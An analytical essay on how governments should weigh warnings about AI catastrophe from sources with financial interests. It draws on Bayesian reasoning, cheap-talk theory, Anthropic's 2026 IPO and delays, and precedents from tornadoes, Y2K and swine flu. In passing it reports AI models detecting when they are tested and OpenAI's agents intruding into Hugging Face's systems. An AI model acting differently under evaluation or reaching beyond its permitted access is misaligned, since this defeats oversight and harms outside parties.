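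People who dismiss AI risk also have interests. Investors, chip makers and the political groups that the industry funds all stand to lose if governments slow AI down. At the price Anthropic set for its shares, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, was among the companies due to buy shares privately. These interests don't make their reassurances false, but a critic who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount a chip maker's assurance that there is nothing to worry about.

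### How large the discount should be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the discount. It compares how often a source would warn if the risk were high with how often it would warn if the risk were low:

P(high | warning) = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the prior probability that the risk is high, a is the probability that the source warns when the risk is high, and b is the probability that it warns when the risk is low.

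Suppose a minister thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is high. In 1,000 situations like hers, the risk would be high in 50 and low in 950. A neutral source that warns 90 per cent of the time when the risk is high and 10 per cent of the time when it is low would give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Since 45 of the 140 warnings are correct, hearing one should raise her estimate to about 32 per cent.

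A source that gains from alarm might give the same 45 correct warnings but also warn in 60 per cent of the low-risk cases, adding 570 false ones. Its warning raises her estimate only to about 7 per cent. A source that loses by warning might warn in just half of the high-risk cases and 2 per cent of the low-risk ones, giving 25 correct warnings and 19 false ones. A warning from that source should raise her estimate to about 57 per cent.

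| Source | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 57% | 2.6% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often an AI company would warn about a danger that wasn't there. Most of the argument about Anthropic is over whether that rate is nearer 10 or 60 per cent.

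Still, some conclusions hold for any plausible numbers. The source that gains from alarm is just as good as the neutral one at noticing real dangers, and its warnings are weaker evidence only because so many are false. However biased it is, its warning shouldn't lower the minister's estimate below the original 5 per cent unless it is more likely to warn when the risk is low than when it is high. "They would say that" is therefore a reason for her to return to her earlier estimate, but not to think the danger is a hoax.

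The last column applies to the people who reassure her. If a chip maker that would lose sales by warning says nothing, her estimate should fall only from 5 to 2.6 per cent, because the chip maker would probably have kept quiet anyway. Silence from a company that is eager to warn would lower her estimate further.

Several biased warnings can together provide more evidence than one, but only if they are independent. If five sources that gain from alarm each reached their own conclusion from their own evidence, their warnings would raise the estimate to about 29 per cent. AI companies share many incentives and hire from one another, so five warnings from them should raise it much less. AISI's warnings also lack independence to the extent that they rely on the developers' own figures.

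### Cheap talk

In the table, a source can only warn or stay silent, but a real expert can choose his words. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, examines how much such an expert can tell a decision-maker who wants something different. The expert and the decision-maker both know that their interests differ, the expert faces no penalty for anything he says, and the decision-maker can't check it.

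In a simple version, the danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The minister wants her response to match the danger. The expert knows the true value and wants her response to be 10 points stronger than that. If he names an exact number, she will assume he has added 10 and subtract 10, which gives him a reason to add 20. Before long, she can learn nothing from his numbers.

He can still tell her something by being vague. Suppose he says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. She responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 30, he would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 30 he prefers 15, and above 30 he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

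In this example, "low" covers 30 points and "high" covers 70, so an expert who wants more action than the policymaker does gives her more precise information when he reports low risk than when he reports high risk. The more they disagree about the right response, the less information he can convey. Once he wants a response at least 25 points stronger than she does, his reports carry no information.

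Real experts also have reputations to protect and usually speak to a minister more than once, which helps to keep them honest. But Crawford and Sobel's result shows that distrust does harm even when the expert knows the truth and would like to share most of it. The result assumes that the expert gives up nothing by speaking and that nobody can check the claims, so a warning should carry more weight if the person giving it gives something up to do so, or if someone else can test it.

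### Is fear a form of marketing?

People who think a forecaster's interests should lower trust in the forecast can point to the timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown. He published it on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said a week later that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* describes Sacks and several commentators as quick to question Amodei's motives. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that the essay was a ploy to promote the share sale, but takes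 Amodei at his word because he thinks the plan has flaws even if it is sincere.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of what the company believes. If fear sells shares, Anthropic's warnings should have been most frightening when it was selling them. The prospectus does contain 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which listed in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before a listing, notes Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Disclosure also protects them legally, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they knew about.

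The tone of the prospectus may be more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from a close reading that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal business. If this one critic is right, Anthropic evidently didn't expect fear to attract investors. That would also be awkward for Amodei, who had warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet, because either he overstated the danger to the public or his company understated it to investors.

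OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the marketing theory very well either. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), Sam Altman said in September that listing in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. A company that profited from alarm would have wanted to list in a month when so many people were alarmed. The article allows that Altman may have been presenting a delay he had already planned as a response to safety concerns.

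Some of what Anthropic's staff have said would also make bad advertising. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned that month and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

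Reporters who know Anthropic's Clark and Amodei tend to believe them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that in his experience of weighing corporate claims, the two "aren't faking it". He is probably right, but sincere people can still be biased. People who already feared AI were more likely to start a company like Anthropic, and once there they had strong reasons to keep believing that the world needed it.

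Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, makes a better version of the marketing charge. He accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried, but says the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve, because this makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. On this view, the reassurance is the self-serving part of the message. Amodei wrote in his November essay that with the right choices "we can make [the risks of AI] very small". He could hardly justify his company's existence if he thought otherwise, and thezvi complains that he asserts the claim without arguing for it. Someone who discounts Amodei's words because of his interests should therefore discount his optimism at least as much as his fear.

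### Is it regulatory capture?

The accusation that Anthropic wants to capture its regulators is easier to test, because the company has published the rules it wants. Its framework, released alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require outside testing for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and automated AI research. It would also let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk.

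These duties would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations of computation and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Nearly all start-ups would be exempt, although Sacks had complained that regulation was harming them. Anthropic would be covered, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was $16.3 billion.

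In November Amodei added that states should be free to go further than any federal law, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A firm trying to capture its regulators would normally want a single weak national standard with some legal immunity instead. thezvi, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points.

Amodei's proposals could also benefit Anthropic. He wants waivers from antitrust law so that the leading companies can coordinate their pace. An agreement among market leaders to slow down would ordinarily look like a cartel, and whoever is ahead gains most from freezing everyone's position. Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so new duties would cost it less than they would cost a rival that had done little. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but said that the frontier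 "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Microsoft also has commercial reasons to hold that view.

A company can also sincerely ask for a rule and then benefit from a weak version of it. Anthropic wrote a separate framework alongside its own safety policy to comply with California's SB 53. thezvi concluded that the company would, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". He doubts that anyone knows how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined developer couldn't game.

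Regulatory capture is a good reason to examine who drafts a rule, whom it exempts and who enforces it, but it gives little reason to disbelieve the danger the rule is meant to address. Untested drugs can be poisonous even if a large drug company welcomes expensive safety trials because its smaller competitors can't afford them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A costly signal supports a claim because someone who didn't believe the claim would lose a lot by sending it. Coxon's resignation looks like a good example. He announced it on X on 8 September 2026 in a post that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they could keep any shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to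 gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Mills doesn't report how many shares he gave up, but they would have become his shortly before the largest stock-market listing in history. Researchers who had resigned from Google over safety left after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he accused both companies of irresponsibility. Strict rules would reduce the value of that equity, which probably makes his warning a little more credible.

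The resignation is strong evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He did report one observation from daily experience, that models detect when people are testing them, but the *International AI Safety Report* had already noted that models were getting better at this.

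Resignations are also subject to a selection effect. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm during the year even if the risk is low. The chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent. The public hears about the person who leaves but not about those who stay, so a single resignation would be very weak evidence about the risk, even if the person gave up a lot to leave. Many resignations among the people who knew the most would be far better evidence. So would agreement from those who stay, which is why Hubinger's reply may deserve more weight than the post he was answering. He was contradicting his employer's interests while still working there.

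### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

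The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Whether the delay is a costly signal depends on what Anthropic gave up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, for example, the delay would use up half that lead. But the company earns its money from models it has already released. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*,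 had reported that existing investors didn't expect slower releases to hurt earnings in the near term.

The company's shares then rose by 15.9 per cent in a day, which seems to weaken the claim that the delay was a sacrifice. Amodei's stake was worth about $19.8 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, so a rise of $14.57 a share made him roughly $3.5 billion richer on paper. But *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other reasons for the rise. Index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indices that day, which obliges some funds to buy them. Traders were also speculating that November revenue had been better than expected, and there were reports of a forthcoming announcement about encryption. One day's price can't separate these causes, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution, though it does make it hard to argue that they punished it.

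By the time Amodei spoke, Anthropic had raised $81 billion, and its seven founders had together sold about $2 billion in shares. Disclosing a delay only after buyers had paid would have put none of that money at risk. However, Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This may well be the same delay. If so, much of the 30 November announcement was not new, but the signal is more convincing because Anthropic disclosed the delay while it was still trying to sell shares.

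A company that didn't believe in catastrophic risk might also have delayed, because the weights are Anthropic's most valuable property and any sensible owner would spend six weeks protecting them. The staff transfers are better evidence of concern about safety itself, since Anthropic loses senior people's work on products for as long as the transfers last. But Amodei describes all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress.

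Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. The difference is defensible because rivals that don't wait could overtake a company that does, but a 14-day wait is weaker evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings than a longer wait would be.

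Thezvi had predicted from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and the delay does count against that prediction. He now says that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. That seems fair. The delay should make people somewhat more confident that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but it is almost no evidence of whether their forecasts are correct.

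### Motive is not evidence of exaggeration

A forecaster with a motive to exaggerate might have done so, but a critic needs other evidence to show that they did, such as private documents that contradict their public statements, different stories for different audiences, or a test that their claim fails. The contrast between Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's September essay is evidence of this kind, although it can't show which of them was slanted.

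Independent tests have mostly supported the companies' claims about what their models can do now. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to hunt for software flaws within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The evidence for the summer 2026 incidents doesn't depend on trusting the companies either. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. These events show that the companies weren't inventing the behaviour they warned about, but not that it will lead to a catastrophe.

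A good independent test can add so much evidence that the discount for a company's motives hardly matters afterwards. Suppose a neutral laboratory runs its own tests for the minister whose estimate rose to 7 per cent after a warning from a company that gains from alarm. The tests come out positive 90 per cent of the time when the risk is high and 10 per cent when it is low. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises her estimate to about 42 per cent, and a negative one cuts it to less than 1 per cent.

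If the laboratory only rechecks figures that the company selected, it might confirm the warning in 60 per cent of low-risk cases, the same rate at which the company issued it. Confirmation would then raise the estimate only from 7 to about 11 per cent. The minister could treat this as some evidence, but would be wrong to treat it as an independent second opinion.

Access therefore matters more than the tester's good intentions. By late November, thezvi thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had not fully kept their promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The companies were letting evaluators in, but full access turned out to be expensive and annoying, and even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic are one result.

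Anthropic's framework would make large developers hire at least one independent evaluator, and an evaluator who depends on a developer for paid work has a reason to go easy on it. Amodei's November proposal would also allow government agencies to do the testing, and he compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. A public body with its own budget and a legal right to the data would have fewer conflicts of interest, though it might still be tempted to find dangers that justify its existence.

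Even a perfect tester can only examine models that exist. The claim that people will lose control of a later system is still a forecast, so a minister has to keep discounting it for the forecaster's interests.

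## When do governments act on warnings, judging by other hazards?

Catastrophe from AI has no precedent, but researchers have studied who listened to decades of official warnings about storms, computer faults, epidemics and wars. Governments seem most likely to act when a source they already trust warns of a specific danger and acting suits them at the time. The evidence is weaker for the common belief that one mistaken warning makes people ignore the next.

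### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of how false alarms affect behavior, because forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters are false. A warning is false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The share of false warnings, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people behave differently where it is high.

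In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Giving people more time to shelter reduced casualties by about the same amount. The weather service therefore couldn't save lives overall by issuing warnings more or less readily.

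Deaths are only indirect evidence of what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. The odds that people had protected themselves fell by about 18 per cent for every ten-point rise in their county's false alarm ratio.

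But hardly anyone knew the false-alarm ratio in their area. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the ratio was above 50 per cent in most areas. Their estimates also did not predict how they acted. People may have learned from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in ways the survey missed. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about their result, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part.

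A larger survey, of more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states, found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in respondents' counties did not predict whether they reported taking action (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*). Respondents guessed that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, while the true average for their counties was about 87 per cent. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, and 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning.

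That last figure deserves little weight, because people can easily promise to behave well next time. The study may also have missed a real effect, because about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false, which left less variation to compare.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze, and varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. More false alarms made participants less willing to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

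False alarms therefore probably do some harm, though not enough for every study to detect. Officials who hold back a warning to protect their credibility also risk damaging it if the hazard strikes. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and missed tornadoes make a system inaccurate just as false alarms do.

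### False alarms and near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, use hurricanes as an example. If one turns away from a city an hour before landfall, the danger was real and the next hurricane is no less dangerous. It is reasonable to trust the forecaster a little less after a false alarm, but not after a near miss.

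A near miss and a false alarm look the same to people who live through them, because in both cases nothing happened to them. If a tornado passes two miles from a house, the warning may count as correct in the official statistics but as a false alarm to the family in the basement. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Those who see it as a disaster that did not occur go on to take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful.

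Politicians could interpret the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as reassurance or as a warning. Those who emphasise that OpenAI contained its agents can conclude that AI companies are able to cope. But Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI took responsibility, and relying on victims to notice attacks leaves safety partly to luck.

### Why tornadoes are an imperfect guide

About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States every year, so forecasters can count their mistakes and residents can, at least in principle, learn how far to trust them. Ministers have no similar record to help them judge warnings of an AI catastrophe.

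Suppose an official is considering warnings from a group of AI forecasters. She thinks the group is equally likely to be as good as tornado forecasters, whose warnings come true about one time in four, or to be useless, with warnings that never come true. After two false alarms, the chance that the group is as good as tornado forecasters falls from 50 to 36 per cent. After ten, it is about 5 per cent. But warnings about AI often take years to resolve, so she may never see ten false alarms. People who cite OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as proof that AI companies raise false alarms are relying on a single case, which concerned the misuse of a far weaker model.

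Responding to a warning about AI can also be much more burdensome than responding to a tornado warning. A family loses perhaps half an hour by sheltering from a tornado that never comes, so they can tolerate a warning system that is usually wrong. Delaying a powerful AI model for a year could cost a company billions and deprive patients of a useful drug. People should demand better evidence before accepting such a delay, but a duty to report incidents is a much smaller burden and needs less evidence to justify it.

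The studies are also about households, which make their own decisions. A government has to persuade a cabinet, find the money and sometimes pass a law, and it usually answers to people who would rather it worked on something else. It also has experts who can explain why the last warning was wrong. Tornado research is useful for predicting how the public will respond to repeated alerts about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are becoming more frequent, but it is a poor guide to how a prime minister will respond to one letter about losing control of AI.

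### Warnings that succeed

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look mistaken afterwards because the disaster didn't happen. People often call this the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term differently, to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for most participants.

The paradox lets forecasters excuse a failed prediction by claiming that the warning worked. Investigators can check this claim by looking at whether people acted in time, what faults they found when they did, and what happened in places that did nothing. These tests give very different results for two famous warnings.

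### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1950 would subtract 50 from 99 and correctly get 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. Experts feared that errors like this would disrupt banks, power stations and payrolls on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent more than $300 billion worldwide on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong.

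The Y2K fault was real. Programmers found and corrected it in a huge number of systems, and some of those they missed failed. A hospital laboratory's computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and so gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

A better argument from sceptics is that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on preparation than the United States or Britain and came through about as well. So did many small businesses that had done almost nothing. If neglect led to catastrophe, these countries and businesses should have suffered one.

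This is good evidence that the most frightening predictions were wrong and that some of the money was wasted, particularly on systems that people could have repaired cheaply after they failed. It is weaker evidence that the world could have ignored the problem. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers, and they benefited from other countries' spending. A software company that corrected a program for its American customers could send the same correction to Italy, and late starters could learn from early ones which faults mattered. The comparison therefore can't show what would have happened if every country had done little.

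AI safety could produce the same pattern. If AISI's tests led a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, every country that used the model would be safer. A government that had not paid for any testing could then point to its own good results as proof that testing was unnecessary.

The Year 2000 problem also had features that made it unusually easy for governments to act on. Everybody knew the deadline. Engineers could explain the fault in a sentence and demonstrate it by setting a computer's clock forward, and the owner of a system could repair it without anyone else's permission. AI-assisted hacking shares some of these features, since a bank can patch its software once someone shows it the flaw. Loss of control has none of them. It has no date, experts disagree about how it would happen, and a government can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

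### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of swine flu, a new influenza virus. The following month British health officials told the National Health Service to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths. The official count the next spring was 457. The government had spent about £1.2 billion, some of it on vaccine it turned out not to need.

The difference arose mainly because the virus was much milder than officials had feared. Prevention explains little of it. Britain did not start vaccinating people until October, after the first wave, and although antiviral drugs may have helped some patients, they can't plausibly account for a difference of more than 60,000 deaths.

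Even so, people still disagree about whether the officials overstated the danger. The 65,000 figure was a worst case for hospitals to plan for, and preparing for it may have been sensible even though it didn't happen. Newspapers understandably put it in headlines, where it looked like a forecast. The WHO's declaration was correct by its own criteria, which covered the virus's spread and not its severity, but many people took "pandemic" to mean mass death. AI companies' danger ratings are easy to misread in the same way, because they measure capability rather than expected harm.

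The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money, and journalists found that some of the WHO's advisers had ties to companies that made flu drugs. But an independent review led by Deirdre Hine judged the British government's response proportionate. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but researchers estimated in 2012 that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people had died in the pandemic's first year, most of them under 65.

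Critics and defenders of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic both have a point, because they are judging different decisions. It was reasonable to order vaccine in the summer of 2009, when nobody knew how deadly the virus would be. But officials could have done more to explain that the worst case was unlikely, and the WHO should have disclosed from the start which of its advisers had worked for drug companies.

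### What voters reward

A government can believe a warning and still do little about it, because voters don't reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined county-level results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, with spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

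When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, even though each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

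The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project might be worth less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones. But it would have to be worth far less for the imbalance in spending to make sense.

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that short memories explain why voters ignored preparedness. Voters ignored it even when a president began and finished the project within one term, and whether the project was large or small. They also ignored relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, but rewarded money that went directly to individuals.

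On this evidence, AI safety is politically unattractive. AISI's tests give everyone a little protection but give nobody a direct payment. If the tests prevent an attack, voters will never find out what harm they avoided. A government could win thanks much more easily by compensating people whose benefit payments a cyberattack had delayed.

Voters do notice how politicians handle a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to how those leaders responded. That gives a prime minister good reason to act visibly in the week after an attack, whatever he thought about the risk beforehand.

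In the same week as Burnham's warning to MPs, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks, The Week reports. The advice is sensible and cost the government almost nothing, but it leaves the preparation to households.

The comparison with floods has limits. Much of what AI experts want is regulation, which costs companies more than it costs taxpayers, and most Americans tell pollsters they want more of it. A politician might therefore win votes by restricting AI companies, even if she could win none by paying for a testing laboratory. Some candidates tried to win votes this way by opposing data centres.

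### Why some warnings persuade

After a catastrophe, journalists usually find someone who predicted it and ask why nobody listened. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda is a well-known example. Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, wondered whether such accounts overstate how good the warnings were and understate how hard it is for officials to know whom to believe. The correct warning is easy to identify in hindsight, but an official at the time has to find it among all the others, including warnings about wars that never started.

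Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* (2019) compares how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It explains the results by the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person who warns and the person warned. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer says the study challenges accounts that "tend to blame decision-makers' lack of receptivity and political will".

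The approach is useful for AI because it puts some of the responsibility on the people who give warnings. A diplomat with a record of good judgement may persuade a minister using facts she would ignore from a campaigner. She also has more to work with if the person warning her explains what is likely to happen and what she could do about it, rather than just calling the situation grave. But even an excellent warning can arrive when she has no time for it.

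These factors fit the change in Britain in November 2026 well. Andy Burnham heard from the directors of his own government's institute, which had technical staff, access to AI companies and no shares to sell. They described a specific process, in which AI companies hand over their research to AI systems, and were already drafting standards he could promote abroad. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), so he had to say something about AI anyway.

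Burnham also had political reasons to take up the warning. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted by The Week, wrote that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue". Robert Booth of The Guardian expected Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to present the country as a power broker between larger states, as Harold Macmillan had tried to do between Kennedy and Khrushchev. A leader seeking that role needs a global problem to solve, which helps to explain why Burnham raised the alarm so publicly, even if his concern was sincere.

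AISI had been trusted for years without getting this response. Ministers had met its earlier findings on cyberattacks with praise and a letter to businesses, so its standing can't be the whole explanation. By November its message had changed, because the directors now thought recursive self-improvement had come much closer. The prime minister and the news had also changed.

In the United States, the first change came in spring 2026, when an administration that had mocked AI safety began discussing a government review of new models before release. The warning came first from Anthropic, which was badly placed to persuade the administration after quarrels with the Pentagon and with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. But the National Security Agency could check for itself Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find serious flaws in software, and this made up for the company's poor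 standing.

Platformer attributes the change to Mythos but also describes other pressures. Public anger about data centres was turning some of Trump's own supporters against his AI policy. Sacks had recently left his post, and officials had to consider that other countries would soon have models as capable as Mythos. Britain may also have had some influence, because people in the administration and the industry said an American review could resemble one Britain was developing.

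The second American change was smaller. In November, two months after calling the danger a hoax, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, and he later agreed with President Xi that some minimal guardrails would be good. No new official assessment had come out, and he cited no expert. His party had just lost control of Congress, and Xi led China, the rival Trump had always given as his main reason for avoiding limits. Trump's situation explains this change better than who warned him or what they said.

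### What came before each change

The three changes had a lot in common, which makes it hard to tell what caused any of them.

| | Britain, November 2026 | United States, May 2026 | United States, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Cyberattack on the DWP, days earlier | No comparable attack, but Mythos had found thousands of software flaws | Attack on Hugging Face, four months earlier |
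| Expert advice | Letter from AISI's directors | Briefings from Anthropic, then the National Security Agency's own use of Mythos | Company heads' calls for a slowdown, in September |
| Elections | None imminent, but a prime minister four months into the job | Midterms six months away | Midterms just lost |
| Rivalry | Dependence on American and Chinese AI, and a G20 presidency to prepare | Fear that other countries would soon have similar models | Talks with Xi |

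Incidents, expert advice, electoral pressure and international rivalry came close together, so these cases alone can't show how much each one mattered. The DWP attack fits the view that only disasters move governments, but the letter followed within days. Expert advice could therefore also have persuaded Burnham, and he may not know himself which did.

Comparing each leader's position with his own a few months earlier helps a little to show what changed it. In September, Trump already faced the Hugging Face attack, urgent warnings from company heads, rivalry with China and an upcoming election, but he called the danger a hoax, so those pressures were evidently not enough to change his position then. By November he had lost the election and met Xi. In Britain, ministers in September knew about the Hugging Face attack and the same warnings, but promised only to listen. The attack on the DWP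 and the letter came afterwards.

The comparison suggests that leaders respond most to what affects them directly, such as a lost election or a broken government computer system. But time had also passed, attacks had become more frequent, and AI models had improved, any of which could have gradually changed a leader's mind. Private records of what Burnham and Trump read, and when, would be better evidence. So would the case of a country that experienced only one of these pressures, such as one whose government received a letter like AISI's when no other pressure was present.
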